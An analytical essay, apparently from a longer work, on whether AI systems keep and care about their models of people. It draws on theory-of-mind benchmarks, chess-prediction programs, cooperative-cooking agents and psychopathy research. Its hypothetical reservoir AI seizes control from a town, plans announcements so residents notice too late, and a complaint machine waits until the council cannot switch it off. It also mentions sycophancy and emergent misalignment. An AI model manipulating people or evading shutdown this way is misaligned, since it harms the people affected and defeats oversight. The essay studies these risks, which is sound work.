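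### Theory of mind after reinforcement learning

Developers train reasoning models with a lot of reinforcement learning, mostly on problems whose answers a program can check. If that kind of training weakened a model's understanding of people, reasoning models should do badly on tests of theory of mind. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models on three such tests. HiToM tests reasoning about beliefs nested up to four deep (such as what Ann thinks Bob thinks), ToMATO covers the mental states of characters in a conversation, and ToMBench covers a broad range of mental states.

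| Models compared (without / with reasoning) | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 / DeepSeek-R1 | 69.4% / 54.9% | 78.2% / 74.9% | 76.3% / 80.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off / on | 55.8% / 48.1% | 70.5% / 64.8% | 67.4% / 72.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off / on | 58.6% / 68.0% | 73.2% / 71.4% | 75.4% / 77.5% |

Reasoning was associated with higher scores on ToMBench, slightly lower scores on ToMATO and mixed results on HiToM. In the two Qwen rows, the scores with and without reasoning come from the same weights, so a lower score with reasoning can't mean that the network has lost an ability. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning after 1,500 tokens, its HiToM score rose from 48.1 to 70.6 percent, well above its score without reasoning.

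Gong and colleagues conclude that long deliberation hurts performance on hard social questions, but part of the effect may come from answers that were cut off before they were finished. They limited most answers to 2,048 tokens, and DeepSeek-R1's mistakes on HiToM were concentrated at around 8,000 to 10,000 characters, which is roughly where an English text reaches that limit.

de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, got a more favorable result with stories that they had altered so that models couldn't rely on familiar versions. With reasoning on, Claude earned 71 percent of the available points, compared with 50 percent with it off. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes". Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. Asked only "Why?", it corrected itself,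 pointing out that Jake had packed the box and written the label. De Haan and colleagues think reasoning makes models more reliable at finding an answer they could already reach, and doesn't give them a new kind of social understanding. There were only 14 altered questions, though, and Claude failed four of them either way.

Training a model on theory of mind itself has had mixed results. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on different combinations of three theory-of-mind datasets. The model improved greatly on the kinds of questions it had trained on. But on a separate test, OpenToM, the trained versions scored between 56.9 and 61.8 percent, compared with 59.2 percent for the original model when told to reason step by step. One version got 94 percent of the fourth-level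 HiToM questions right but only 73 percent of the first-level ones, although questions with more levels of nested beliefs should be harder.

*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) explains why. In HiToM, the right answer is almost always where the object was when the first person named in the question left the scene. A program that follows this rule and ignores what everyone else believes gets 99 percent of the third- and fourth-level questions right. Zhong and colleagues found shortcuts in four of the eight datasets they checked, including all three that Sarangi and Salam had used for training.

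Reinforcement learning with reasoning, using training data without shortcuts, raised the OpenToM score of a Qwen model of the same size from 46 to 89 percent. Supervised fine-tuning raised it to 83 percent and generalized less well to unfamiliar settings. The earlier failure to generalize may therefore have come more from the data than from the method or the model's size. Shortcuts in a test can also hide a loss of this ability, because a model that no longer tracks what people believe could still pass by following a simple rule.

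### What one system keeps

If the engineers at the reservoir trained their AI on pumps and cooling loads for years without replaying any earlier data about people, its answers about the residents would probably get worse quite soon, mainly because it had learned to favor other kinds of answers. A little retraining might restore most of its accuracy. With much more training, the ability itself would erode, and sooner if the network had little spare capacity. No experiment has tracked a model's understanding of people through training that long, so how fast it would erode is unknown.

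The engineers, or the AI, could still load the weights saved before the retraining. The old copy could answer questions about the residents or generate training text to restore the new version's ability to model them. It would still be able to model people, but its information about the residents would stop at the end of its own training. It also wouldn't help a successor that had never learned about people, unless someone connected the two.

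Someone also has to notice that the old copy is needed. An AI might wrongly conclude that the residents can no longer affect its plans, and the worse it has become at predicting people, the less likely it is to realize the mistake. While developers still control the system, they can easily reduce this danger by saving copies and regularly testing whether the current version predicts new human behavior as well as they do.

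## What happens in systems built without any need for people?

Suppose the AI at the reservoir designs its own replacement and trains it only on simulations of pumps, pipes and electrical loads. The replacement never learns that residents have beliefs about the water level or that they get angry when their taps run dry. Once it takes over, it can't predict how residents will behave, even though neither system has forgotten anything.

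The reply that a learned ability persists doesn't apply to this version of the argument, because the successor never had the ability. Human societies can lose knowledge in the same way. In *Evolution and Devolution of Folkbiological Knowledge* (1999), the psychologists Phillip Wolff, Douglas Medin and Connie Pankratz studied references to trees in English writing from the sixteenth century to the twentieth. They reported that everyday knowledge of trees seemed to grow for centuries and then decline in the twentieth. This could happen without anyone forgetting what they had learned, since people who bought their fuel and furniture had less reason to learn about trees or to teach their children about them.

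Scientific botany grew enormously in the meantime, so society as a whole learned more about plants even though most people knew less. Similarly, a few specialized AIs or archives could keep detailed knowledge of people that most successor systems lacked. But farmers, drug companies and curious people had reasons to support botany, and AIs' study of people would also need someone with a reason to support it.

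Unlike a human parent, an AI can copy what it knows into its successor by starting the successor from its own weights. A successor would therefore know nothing about people only if someone trained it that way, deliberately or by oversight.

### Superhuman chess and human moves

Chess offers the clearest test of what a system built without any need for people would know about them, because some of the strongest programs have learned without seeing any human games. McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) tested two kinds of superhuman program in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*. Stockfish, the computer world champion at the time, searched possible moves and rated positions by rules that human experts had written. Leela Chess Zero began with random moves and learned by playing against itself.

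The researchers took positions from games between people on the website Lichess and counted how often each program chose the move the person had played. They left out opening moves, which many players memorize, and moves by players with less than 30 seconds left. Stockfish matched between 33 and 41 percent of the human moves, depending on how far ahead it searched, and the best version of Leela matched 46 percent.

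They then trained a network similar to Leela's to predict the next human move. They made nine versions, called Maia, and trained each on 12 million games between people of about the same skill. Maia correctly predicted 46 to 53 percent of moves, and each version was most accurate for players near the level it had trained on. Letting Maia search ahead, which is essential to Leela's strength, lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points.

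Weakening the chess program Stockfish didn't make it play like a weak person. The versions that searched least were much easier to beat, but the strongest versions were best at predicting the moves of players at almost every level. Beginners' mistakes evidently differ from those a champion would make with less time to think.

Superhuman skill brought some ability to predict people. As Leela trained against itself, its best accuracy at predicting human moves rose from 26 percent for an early version to 46 percent for a late one. People often find good moves, so a program that also finds them will match many human choices by accident. But it lacks a model of how people make mistakes. Maia predicted human moves of almost every quality better than Leela did, including serious blunders.

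Later models have widened the gap. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the separate versions with one model that takes both players' ratings into account. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which also uses the last few positions. The three studies used different games, so the percentages below are comparable only within a column.

| Program | What it learned from | 2020 test | 2024 test | 2026 test |
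|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Expert rules and search | 33–41% | 38–40% | |
| Leela | Games against itself | up to 46% | 44–45% | |
| Maia | Human games | 46–53% | 49–51% | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | Human games | | 53.3% | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Human text | | | 53.7% |
| Allie | Human games | | | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | Human games | | | 57.1% |

GPT-3.5, a general language model, predicted people's moves slightly better than Maia-2, although it had the advantage of seeing the game's earlier moves. In the 2024 test, the strongest version of Leela predicted people's moves no better than a much weaker one, so getting even stronger at chess seems to help little with prediction.

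Monroe and colleagues also trained a network of the same design as Maia-3 on games that Leela had played against itself. The network made Leela much stronger, and Leela went on to win three online tournaments in which Stockfish also competed. The same design can therefore predict people or beat them, depending mainly on what the network learns from. Being good at chess doesn't prevent a system from also understanding chess players, but something has to lead it to learn about them.

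### Could the successor find out later?

Leela was choosing the best move, whereas Maia was predicting the move a person would play, so Leela's score in this comparison doesn't measure how well it could predict people if that were its task.

A network can contain much more information than its output shows. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied chess positions in which Maia-2 blunders when it imitates a weak player but finds the best move when it imitates a strong one. Simple readouts of its internal state could identify 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, with about 96 percent accuracy whichever player it was imitating. When the researchers retrained only the output layer, about 8 percent of the network's weights, its rate of finding the best move rose from 14.4 to 82.8 percent while it was still set to imitate the weakest players.

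Leela might also contain some unused knowledge about people, but there is less reason to expect it. Maia-2 had to learn good chess to predict good players, whereas Leela could learn to win against itself without learning which mistakes amateurs make. A fairer test would retrain Leela's output layer on a small number of human games and measure how much better it predicted human moves.

A capable successor could also learn about people from data, if anyone had kept it. How much it would need depends on what it has already learned. *Matilda* (2026), a study of chess programs guided by human play, describes two ways of adapting the chess model Maia to an individual. Retraining Maia on one player's games took at least 5,000 games to help. A later method needs only about 20 because it starts by comparing the new player with players the model has already modeled. A successor that had never modeled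 anyone would have no one to compare a new person with.

This affects whether modeling people is worthwhile. In the reservoir example, when the AI would lose 50 if the town resisted, an AI that already understands people gains 4 each summer from a forecast that is worth 9 and takes 5 to produce. A successor that first had to use 40 to learn about people in general would need ten summers to recover that amount. If it expected the town to lose its remaining power sooner than that, it would do better not to learn about people.

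### Cooking with a stranger

An opponent's unexpected mistake usually helps a chess program, so the program loses little by misunderstanding people. An AI that misunderstands a partner can lose much more. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games. In the competitive game, the AI assumes the person will play well and picks the option that guarantees it 3 points. When the person makes a mistake, the AI gets 7. In the cooperative game, the AI makes the same assumption and picks the option that should give both players 8 points, but the person makes a mistake and they get 1.

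To study cooperation, the researchers built a simple version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a kitchen and earn points by cooking three onions into soup and serving it on a plate. Some agents trained only with copies of themselves or with other AIs. Another trained with a simple imitation of human play, which the researchers made from recordings of about 16 games per kitchen.

The agents trained without human data did very well with their usual partners but far worse with a second imitation of human play. The researchers then paired the agents with 60 real people. The agent with some human data did better than the others in three of the five kitchens and about as well in the other two. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation, probably in part because real people learned to accommodate a partner that did not adjust to them.

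In a kitchen with two pots, an agent trained with itself used only one. It waited for its human partner to serve soup from that pot while the person was filling the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents would only go around in one direction and kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

These agents needed their partners, so they lost points when they misjudged them. If an AI didn't need people, misjudging them wouldn't lower its score, and its training wouldn't correct the mistakes, even though people would still have to get out of its way.

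### What the failures were about

Carroll and colleagues thought their agents failed because they had learned nothing about humans. They also considered a simpler explanation, that agents that play only with copies of themselves encounter too few situations. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) later provided good evidence for the simpler one.

Researchers trained ten agents separately and then paired them with one another. In the hardest of the original kitchens, an agent averaged 163 points with a copy of itself and 59 with an unfamiliar agent. The researchers then repeated the training but started the practice games from situations that had come up between mismatched partners. Each agent still practiced only with itself, yet its average with unfamiliar agents rose to 140. Much of the original drop in score apparently came from being in unfamiliar situations and had little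 to do with understanding the other cook.

This helps explain a counterexample, in which an agent cooperated well with people after practicing only with other AIs. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained it with a method they called Fictitious Co-Play, described in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They first trained 32 agents, each with copies of itself and from a different random start, and saved a copy of each at three stages: untrained, half-trained and fully trained. A new agent then learned to work with all 96 partners, whose habits and competence varied widely.

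When 114 people played with the Fictitious Co-Play agent and several others, they scored highest with it and preferred it to the rest, including one that had trained with an imitation of human play. In tests with an imitation human, the team delivered an average of 10.6 soups when the agent had also practiced with incompetent partners, but only 4.7 when it had practiced with fully trained partners alone.

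A system can learn to work with people without any data about them, but that doesn't mean systems built without any need for people would do so. Strouse and colleagues wanted a good partner for humans and chose the training method for that purpose. They also point out that their agent knew the goal of the game in advance and wasn't designed to work out what people want.

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) shows what can happen when a person wants something other than the highest score. In one kitchen, tomato soup takes many more steps than onion soup, so a population of AIs trained to score points makes only onion soup. A person who dislikes onions may still want to make tomato soup. The Fictitious Co-Play agent, which had never trained with such a partner, spoiled the person's soup.

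Human data was also more valuable in a more complicated kitchen game. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, had 80 people play with several agents in a kitchen where players could make either of two soups and a wrong ingredient could ruin the dish. An agent trained with an imitation of human play did better than Fictitious Co-Play and two newer methods that used only simulated partners. The method that did best learned from many simulated games and then adjusted to a small number of human ones.

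Cooperation is harder still when one partner knows something that the other doesn't. Gessler and colleagues designed new kitchens in which only one cook could see the recipe and had to convey it to the other, for example by putting the right ingredient in the pot. Agents that had trained together did this with private signals and averaged at least 145 points. Agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play averaged between 1 and 46 with unfamiliar AI partners. These kitchens require something closer to theory of mind, since a cook has to work out what the other knows from the other's actions.

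The agents in these studies were small networks that had learned only their kitchen tasks, so their results don't show how well today's language-based agents would cook with people. The studies are more useful for showing what a system does and doesn't learn when its training contains no people. Practice with varied partners can replace data about humans when everyone has the same goal and the same information, but it is a poor substitute when goals or information differ.

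### Do today's systems still start from human text?

Leading AI systems, unlike Leela, start as language models trained on human writing. Many recent methods for improving language models are nevertheless advertised as using no data. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) cites several, including Absolute Zero and R-Zero, in which a model learns by attempting problems that it or another copy has made up. "Zero data" usually means that people supplied no new problems or answers, but the model has normally already been trained on a great deal of human text.

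Such methods do reduce people's role in later training. *J-Zero* (2026) combines the roles of setting a challenge, solving it and judging the answer, so no human rater has to choose between answers. Training this way puts less pressure on a model to learn what human raters like, though the model keeps much of what it learned from its original training text.

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, went further and removed the text. They started with two random networks. One wrote short computer programs, and the other tried to predict their output one byte at a time. The researchers rewarded the first network for programs that built on what the second had recently been learning, because rewarding it for output that was hard to predict would have encouraged it to produce random noise.

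They then tested the second network on English text, images, music, speech and DNA. They had not used any of these to adjust its weights, but they had used some text and DNA to choose training settings such as the learning rate. The network's predictions improved steadily as they spent more computation on the self-play.

Cowsik and colleagues think the network learned general patterns that occur in almost any kind of data, such as copying and nesting, which they distinguish from the particular facts of any one dataset. Most of what an AI would need to know about people consists of such facts. A network might learn from programs that sequences often repeat, but it couldn't learn from them that people resent losing their water, or that someone who was out buying snacks doesn't know the wine has moved.

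The researchers describe their work as a proof of concept and attribute the progress of language models so far to training on Internet data. Their work shows that building a general-purpose successor to these models without human text is a real research goal. They pursue it because such training would be limited by computing power instead of by the supply of human knowledge, and a powerful AI might find that reason just as attractive.

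On the other hand, human text is already available and contains much of what people know about chemistry, engineering and mathematics. An AI building a successor would probably want it to have that knowledge, and learning from human text would also give the successor some understanding of people. The successor would be less likely to gain that understanding if its designer kept only technical writing or had found a more efficient way to teach the same science.

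In an intermediate case, successors would learn mainly from text written by earlier AIs, so their knowledge of people would be secondhand. Assistants are already slightly worse than their base models at predicting human behavior, so a successor that learned only from assistants' writing might inherit their errors and add its own.

### When the picture of people goes out of date

A system can also keep its ability to understand people while its information about them goes out of date, as when the reservoir AI relied on a survey from before the dialysis clinic opened. Chess offers some evidence of how quickly this can happen. In a test that used the version closest to each player's rating, the original Maia models, published in 2020, still matched 51.6 percent of players' moves in games from 2022, about the same share as in the original study. The two sets contained different kinds of games,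 so the comparison is rough, but ordinary chess players don't seem to have become much harder to predict in those few years.

Go may be different. *Matilda* describes a network, made for the Go program KataGo, that imitates human players of a given strength and era. The era matters because the way people play has changed. A model that had seen only very old games could understand Go well and still expect today's players to choose moves that have gone out of fashion.

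People also change in response to AI. Carroll and colleagues trained their imitation human on recordings of people cooking with other people, and it was much worse at predicting people cooking with an AI. During a game, people learned which way the agent tended to move and started avoiding its path. The imitation couldn't do this because it had no way to learn from its partner.

A powerful AI would probably change people's behavior far more than a cooking partner does. After losing control of the reservoir, residents might fill their bathtubs every night, dig wells or move away. The AI's records would describe how residents used water before it took control, so its forecasts could soon become unreliable unless it had some reason to collect new records.

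## Does an accurate model of people restrain an agent that does not care about them?

Suppose the AI at the reservoir keeps its full understanding of people. It studies the town every night and knows to the hour when the dialysis clinic will run out of water. It could use that knowledge to schedule its pumping so that the clinic keeps its supply. It could also pump anyway, or work out which announcement would keep residents from noticing until it was too late to object.

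The second reply to the argument is that the AI's goals determine how it uses its model of people. The model predicts what would happen under each plan, and the goals determine which outcome the AI prefers. A nurse and a swindler may both notice that an old man is lonely, and the swindler may notice it sooner. If an AI gives people's welfare no weight, an accurate model of them won't by itself protect them.

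### What a better forecast does for the town

In the earlier example, pumping heavily from the reservoir was worth 100 to the AI, minus whatever it lost if the town resisted, and piping water from a lake was worth 80. Suppose the town can no longer resist, and heavy pumping would do residents 200 units of harm. If the AI counts each unit of that harm as a loss of w, heavy pumping is worth 100 − 200w, and the AI switches to the lake once w is above 0.1. If w is zero, it pumps from the reservoir whether the harm is 200 units or 200,000, so a more accurate estimate of the harm would not change its choice.

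While the town can still resist, an accurate model changes what an uncaring AI does, but not always in the town's favor. If resistance would reduce the AI's payoff by 50, a perfect forecast makes it switch from heavy pumping to the lake in the summers when residents would resist, so they keep more of their water. If resistance would reduce its payoff by 100, the AI would use the lake every summer without a forecast, to avoid resistance. A perfect forecast then lets it pump heavily whenever residents wouldn't resist, which leaves the town worse off than if the AI understood it less.

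### Knowing what people want without wanting it

People sometimes argue that a superintelligent AI couldn't carry out an instruction in a disastrous way, because it would be smart enough to know what we meant. The usual answer is that "the genie knows but doesn't care", a phrase that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith cites in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*

Suppose a town council builds a machine to handle complaints about the water, and training gives the machine the goal of minimizing the number of complaints. The machine considers several plans, including repairing the pipes and disconnecting the complaints line. It predicts how people would react to each plan and correctly concludes that the council wanted it to repair the pipes. But to the machine, that conclusion is just another fact about the world, like the price of pipes. It ranks the plans by how many complaints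 the council would receive, so it ranks disconnecting the line first because the council would then receive none.

The machine hasn't misunderstood anyone, so making it smarter wouldn't solve the problem. A smarter machine would also foresee that the council would object and might switch it off, so it would have a reason to leave the line connected until the council could no longer switch it off. Bostrom's imagined AI uses its knowledge of what its sponsor wants in the same way when it hides its plan to put electrodes in the sponsor's brain.

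The genie argument shows that knowing what people want isn't enough, but that knowledge could still be very useful to developers. If they managed to give a machine the goal of doing what people mean, its understanding of people would fill in most of the details. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on their If Anyone Builds It website. They think the approach could work in principle because nobody would have to list every human preference, but they consider current training methods much too crude to produce such a goal.

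### Understanding and concern in psychopathy

Psychopaths are the obvious example of people who seem to understand others without caring about them. Clinicians usually measure psychopathy with a checklist of 20 traits and behaviors, including superficial charm, manipulativeness and lack of guilt. In Neuroscience News' *Psychopaths' Disregard for Others is Not Automatic*, the psychologist Arielle Baskin-Sommers describes the puzzle of why psychopaths do so much harm when they must understand other people's thoughts to manipulate them.

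In 2018, she and her colleagues Lindsey Drayton and Laurie Santos published an experiment with 106 men in high-security prison. Each man played a computer game that showed dots and an avatar dressed as an inmate, who could not always see all the dots. Sometimes the man had to say how many dots he could see, and sometimes how many the avatar could see. People are usually slower to answer that they see two dots when the avatar sees only one, as if they can't ignore the avatar's view.

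Men with higher psychopathy scores showed less of this slowing. But when asked for the avatar's view, they could give it, and their own view interfered about as much as it did for the other men. It seems they could take another's perspective but didn't do so automatically. The men least affected by the avatar's view also tended to have more assault charges.

*Thinking about Others' Minds*, a study of boys with conduct problems, reports that Drayton and her colleagues suggested this habit lets psychopaths avoid processing the emotional consequences of what they do to people. If so, the experiment gives some support to the original argument as well as to the reply. The men could model others when they had a reason to, but doing so only then may have made it easier to hurt them. A correlation with assault charges can't establish this, though, because a man who doesn't care about others might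 both pay them less attention and hit them more often.

The game also may not measure automatic perspective-taking at all. Researchers have found the same kind of effect when an arrow replaces the figure, and *Visual perspective taking is not automatic in a simplified Dot task* disputes the usual interpretation with evidence from newly sighted children, schoolchildren and adults. The prisoners may instead have differed in how strongly a figure on a screen directed their attention to one side.

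Larger reviews find that psychopathy is associated with less concern for others and, to a lesser degree, less understanding of them. *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy* (Campos, Pasion and colleagues, 2022) combined 477 records covering 142,692 people. It distinguished cognitive empathy (understanding what others think and feel) from affective empathy (responding emotionally to it). People higher in psychopathy scored 0.40 standard deviations lower on affective empathy and 0.22 lower on cognitive empathy. Groups defined by antisocial behavior showed the reverse pattern, scoring 0.43 lower on cognitive empathy and 0.11 lower on affective empathy.

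*Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) pooled 42 studies with 7,463 participants and found that people with more psychopathic traits did worse on tests of theory of mind. The association was stronger for interpersonal and emotional traits, such as callousness, than for impulsive and antisocial ones. Some of this could reflect a lack of effort on the tests, since the prisoners took the avatar's view mainly when they had to, but the reviews don't establish that.

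Comparisons with autism separate understanding people from caring about them more clearly. The review *The relationship between psychopathy and autism* describes a study of 110 adults by Lockwood and colleagues. Adults with more psychopathic traits responded less to other people's emotions but were no worse at taking their perspective. Those with more autistic traits had more trouble taking others' perspective but responded normally to their emotions. In *Feeling, caring, knowing*, boys with psychopathic tendencies reported caring less about the feelings of someone they had hurt than autistic boys or a comparison group. They cared especially little when they imagined hurting the person deliberately to get something.

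*Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* describes two brain imaging studies with similar results. In both, people with psychopathic traits could work out what others were feeling as well as other people could, but had unusual brain activity while they did it. In one of the studies, callous adolescents had a weaker response in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. But the researchers measured the response over each whole trial, so the difference may have come from looking at the pictures rather than from reasoning about the people in them.

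This evidence about psychopaths matters even if an AI would not resemble one, because it counts against the claim that any mind that understands people well must also care about them. We can't infer from it how often a mind with a different origin would understand people without caring about them, and even in humans, understanding and caring are somewhat correlated.

### When insight makes people more selfish

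Most people care about others to some extent, but thinking about another person's point of view can still make them behave worse. In *When perspective taking increases taking*, Epley, Caruso and Bazerman (2006) asked people to divide scarce resources. In one experiment, which Harvard's Program on Negotiation describes in *When we expect selfish behavior*, participants had to share a supply of good chocolate chips for a cookie-baking contest. Some considered only their own fair share, while others first considered what would be fair for the other people.

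The second group decided that a smaller share was fair for themselves, but then took more chips than the first group did. Epley and colleagues explain that when people consider what their competitors are thinking, they expect those competitors to be greedy, and protect themselves by being greedy first. The effect was weaker when people were cooperating.

Jason Pierce and colleagues (2013) found something similar with dishonesty. In one experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Dark Side of Empathy*, 70 business students recalled someone they had either competed or cooperated with, then imagined negotiating with that person. Half thought about their own approach to the negotiation, and half thought about the tactics the other person would use. Students who had recalled a competitor were more willing to use unethical tactics if they had thought about the other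 person's tactics, but thinking about the other person's tactics made no difference for those who had recalled a partner.

In another experiment, 233 business students went through the same exercises and then had four minutes to solve four anagrams. Only two of the anagrams had solutions (CRKO can become "rock" or "cork"), so anyone who reported solving more than two was lying. Among students who had considered the other side's tactics, those who had recalled a competitor were more likely to exaggerate than those who had recalled a partner. The anagrams had nothing to do with the competitor, so the students' dishonesty had spread beyond the rivalry.

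These experiments don't quite show what an accurate model does, because the researchers told people to think about others without giving them any new information. *Perspective Mistaking*, by Eyal, Steffel and Epley, reports 25 experiments on whether such instructions make people more accurate. It concludes that understanding someone's mind requires "getting perspective, not taking perspective", meaning finding out what the person thinks instead of imagining it. The students may therefore have been reacting to rivals they imagined to be worse than the real ones, and an agent with a more accurate model might find less to defend itself against. That would help only if the agent's hostility came from fear, since an AI that wanted all the water in the reservoir would still want it after learning that the residents were generous.

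### When understanding helps both sides

People can also benefit from being understood by someone who has no particular concern for them. In *Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent* (2008), Galinsky, Maddux and colleagues had business students negotiate the sale of a gas station. The buyer's maximum price was below the seller's minimum, so they couldn't agree on price alone. But the seller needed money for a sailing trip and a job afterward, and the buyer needed people to manage the station. If they discovered this, they could agree on a lower price and a future job for the seller.

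In 76 pairs, the researchers told some buyers to imagine what the owner was thinking and what interests they had in selling, others to imagine what the owner was feeling, and the rest just to concentrate on their own role.

| What the buyer concentrated on | Pairs that reached a deal | Seller's satisfaction with how the buyer treated them (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Their own role | 39% | 5.0 |
| The seller's feelings | 54% | 6.3 |
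| The seller's thoughts and interests | 76% | 5.7 |

Buyers who considered the seller's thoughts reached significantly more deals than those who concentrated on their own role. Their advantage over buyers who considered the seller's feelings was not quite significant. Buyers who considered feelings left the sellers happiest but didn't reach significantly more deals than the control group.

The sellers did better when buyers understood their interests, even though nobody had asked the buyers to care about the sellers. But a seller could refuse any offer, so the buyer had to find one the seller would accept. If the buyer could have taken the station without paying, he might have used the same insight into the seller's plans to wait until the seller left on the sailing trip. Understanding helped the seller because the buyer needed the seller's agreement, and a very powerful AI might stop needing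 people's agreement.

A much larger analysis of behavior at work, Longmire and Harrison's (2018) *Seeing their side versus feeling their pain*, combined 304 independent samples to separate the effects of perspective-taking from those of concern. Perspective-taking and concern both made people more supportive of others, but concern had the stronger effect. In negotiations and similar situations, perspective-taking helped people get more for themselves, while concern put them at a disadvantage. When one person's gain was another's loss, the benefits of perspective-taking for others shrank or reversed, but those of concern did not.

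Longmire and Harrison also found that perspective-taking was especially beneficial when the person doing it had a lot of power, while the benefits of concern were about the same whether people had power or not. The result for perspective-taking gives some reason to worry if the powerful stop doing it. But the people in these samples had colleagues, reputations and usually some concern for others, so we can't infer from this finding how a powerful agent with none of these would use its insight.

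### Does imagining someone's feelings create concern?

Perhaps a person who thinks carefully about what someone is going through can't help caring. Psychologists have often tested this by playing participants a recorded interview with someone in trouble. They ask some participants to imagine how that person feels, ask others to remain objective and detached, and give the rest no instructions. Afterward, everyone rates how sympathetic, tender and compassionate they feel.

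*Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?* (McAuliffe, Carter, Berhane and two colleagues, 2020) gathered 177 comparisons from 85 papers. Participants who imagined the other person's feelings reported 0.68 standard deviations more concern than those who tried to stay objective. On its own, this looks like good evidence that taking someone's perspective creates concern.

Comparisons with groups given no instructions suggest instead that most of the gap in the original comparison came from people suppressing concern they would otherwise have felt. Trying to stay objective lowered concern by 0.45 standard deviations relative to no instructions (95 percent interval 0.35 to 0.55). Imagining the other person's feelings raised it by only 0.08 (95 percent interval −0.02 to 0.17), which wasn't statistically significant.

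These results fit two views of how modeling and concern are related. On the first, people who hear about suffering already imagine it, so telling them to imagine it adds little. The instruction to stay objective asks them not to imagine what the person has been through, and their concern falls when they follow it. This suggests that people's concern depends partly on continuing to imagine the suffering. On the second view, people are already concerned about someone in trouble, and thinking harder about that person's feelings neither creates that concern nor adds much to it.

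Either way, the participants, mostly college students, could already feel concern. Changing what they attend to can reduce that concern, but it doesn't follow that an agent with no concern would acquire some by attending more. Participants also reported their own concern, and those who had just been told to stay detached may have felt that they should report less.

### The same knowledge in the service of different goals

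AI systems can already use the same knowledge of people for quite different purposes. Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, points out that better theory of mind could help AI systems cooperate with people but also deceive and manipulate them. An assistant that correctly predicts what a user wants to hear can use the prediction to break bad news gently or to leave it out. The Common Reader's *Time to Turn Psychopathy Over to AI?* describes a version of ChatGPT that started flattering users instead of giving them the facts, after its developers had rewarded it for answers that people found helpful.

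The same essay compares psychopathy with emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task changes its behavior well beyond that task. In the best-known example, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model to write insecure code. The model then behaved badly in many situations unrelated to programming.

Insecure code contains very little information about human psychology, so training on it probably didn't teach the model much about people or erase much of what it knew. It seems more likely to have changed how the model used that knowledge. Researchers could test this directly by having the model predict people's choices in psychology experiments before and after the training, as Binz and colleagues did with ordinary assistants. If its predictions stayed about as accurate while its treatment of people got much worse, that would be a clear case of a model losing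 concern for people, or something that had worked like concern, while still understanding them.

Two other experiments come close to this. Zheng and colleagues made a chat model obedient, then used ten examples of refusals to train it to refuse harmful requests again. It could presumably recognize such requests throughout. Whether the late version of o3 kept its promise to a supervisor depended mainly on what Højmark and colleagues had led it to believe about the grader. Neither experiment measured how well the model understood people, but in both, further training greatly changed how it treated them.

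### Could modeling people produce concern by itself?

In *Why superintelligence is necessarily empathetic*, Aaron White, the founder of an AI company, argues against the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. White defines intelligence as the ability to build an accurate and compact model of the world. The world includes people, whose behavior depends on beliefs, fears and desires that nobody can observe directly, so the best way to predict them in unfamiliar situations is to simulate how their minds work. White thinks that a good enough simulation of another mind is the same thing as empathy.

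He acknowledges that con artists are an obvious counterexample, but replies that a con artist's model of the victim covers only the few situations in which the con artist plans to exploit them, whereas a superintelligence would have to predict people in every situation. But a more complete model would presumably make someone a better con artist. An AI also needs to predict people only where their behavior affects its choices, and for a powerful AI there may be few such situations.

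White then argues that a system would be incoherent if it represented suffering as an important cause of events but gave suffering no weight in its decisions. This confuses being important as a cause with being important for its own sake. A rat catcher has to know how hungry the rats are, because hungry rats take more risks to reach the bait. Their hunger matters a great deal to the plan, but the rat catcher makes no mistake by giving their comfort no weight. Likewise, the AI at the reservoir could treat residents' distress as a cause of lawsuits, plan around it accurately and still not care about it.

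White concedes that an agent can model others without caring about them, as a chess grandmaster understands the opponent's plans without wanting them to succeed. He offers other reasons to expect a superintelligence to care. One is that as an AI revises its picture of the world, goals stated in old terms, such as making paperclips, may stop making sense, while the experiences of minds remain a basic feature of any accurate picture. But an AI that revised its concept of a paperclip could look for the nearest equivalent in its new terms. White also argues that an AI could never be sure it was the most powerful agent around, and so should make a habit of cooperating. That is a good reason for caution, but it appeals only to the AI's self-interest, and it would disappear if the AI became confident that nobody stronger was watching.

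A weaker version of White's idea fits humans quite well. We may predict what others feel partly by simulating their situation with our own emotions, so that imagining someone's pain is a little painful. Yudkowsky counts this among the accidents of human history that he thinks made us kind, and he doubts that AIs would share it. An AI built very differently from us could predict that a burn hurts without feeling anything like pain.

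Language models complicate this, because they learn by predicting text that people wrote. To predict what a frightened person will write next, a model may have to represent something about fear, and it can use that representation when it speaks as an assistant. But it also learns to predict what the person frightening them will write, and being able to represent both people doesn't determine whose side the assistant takes.

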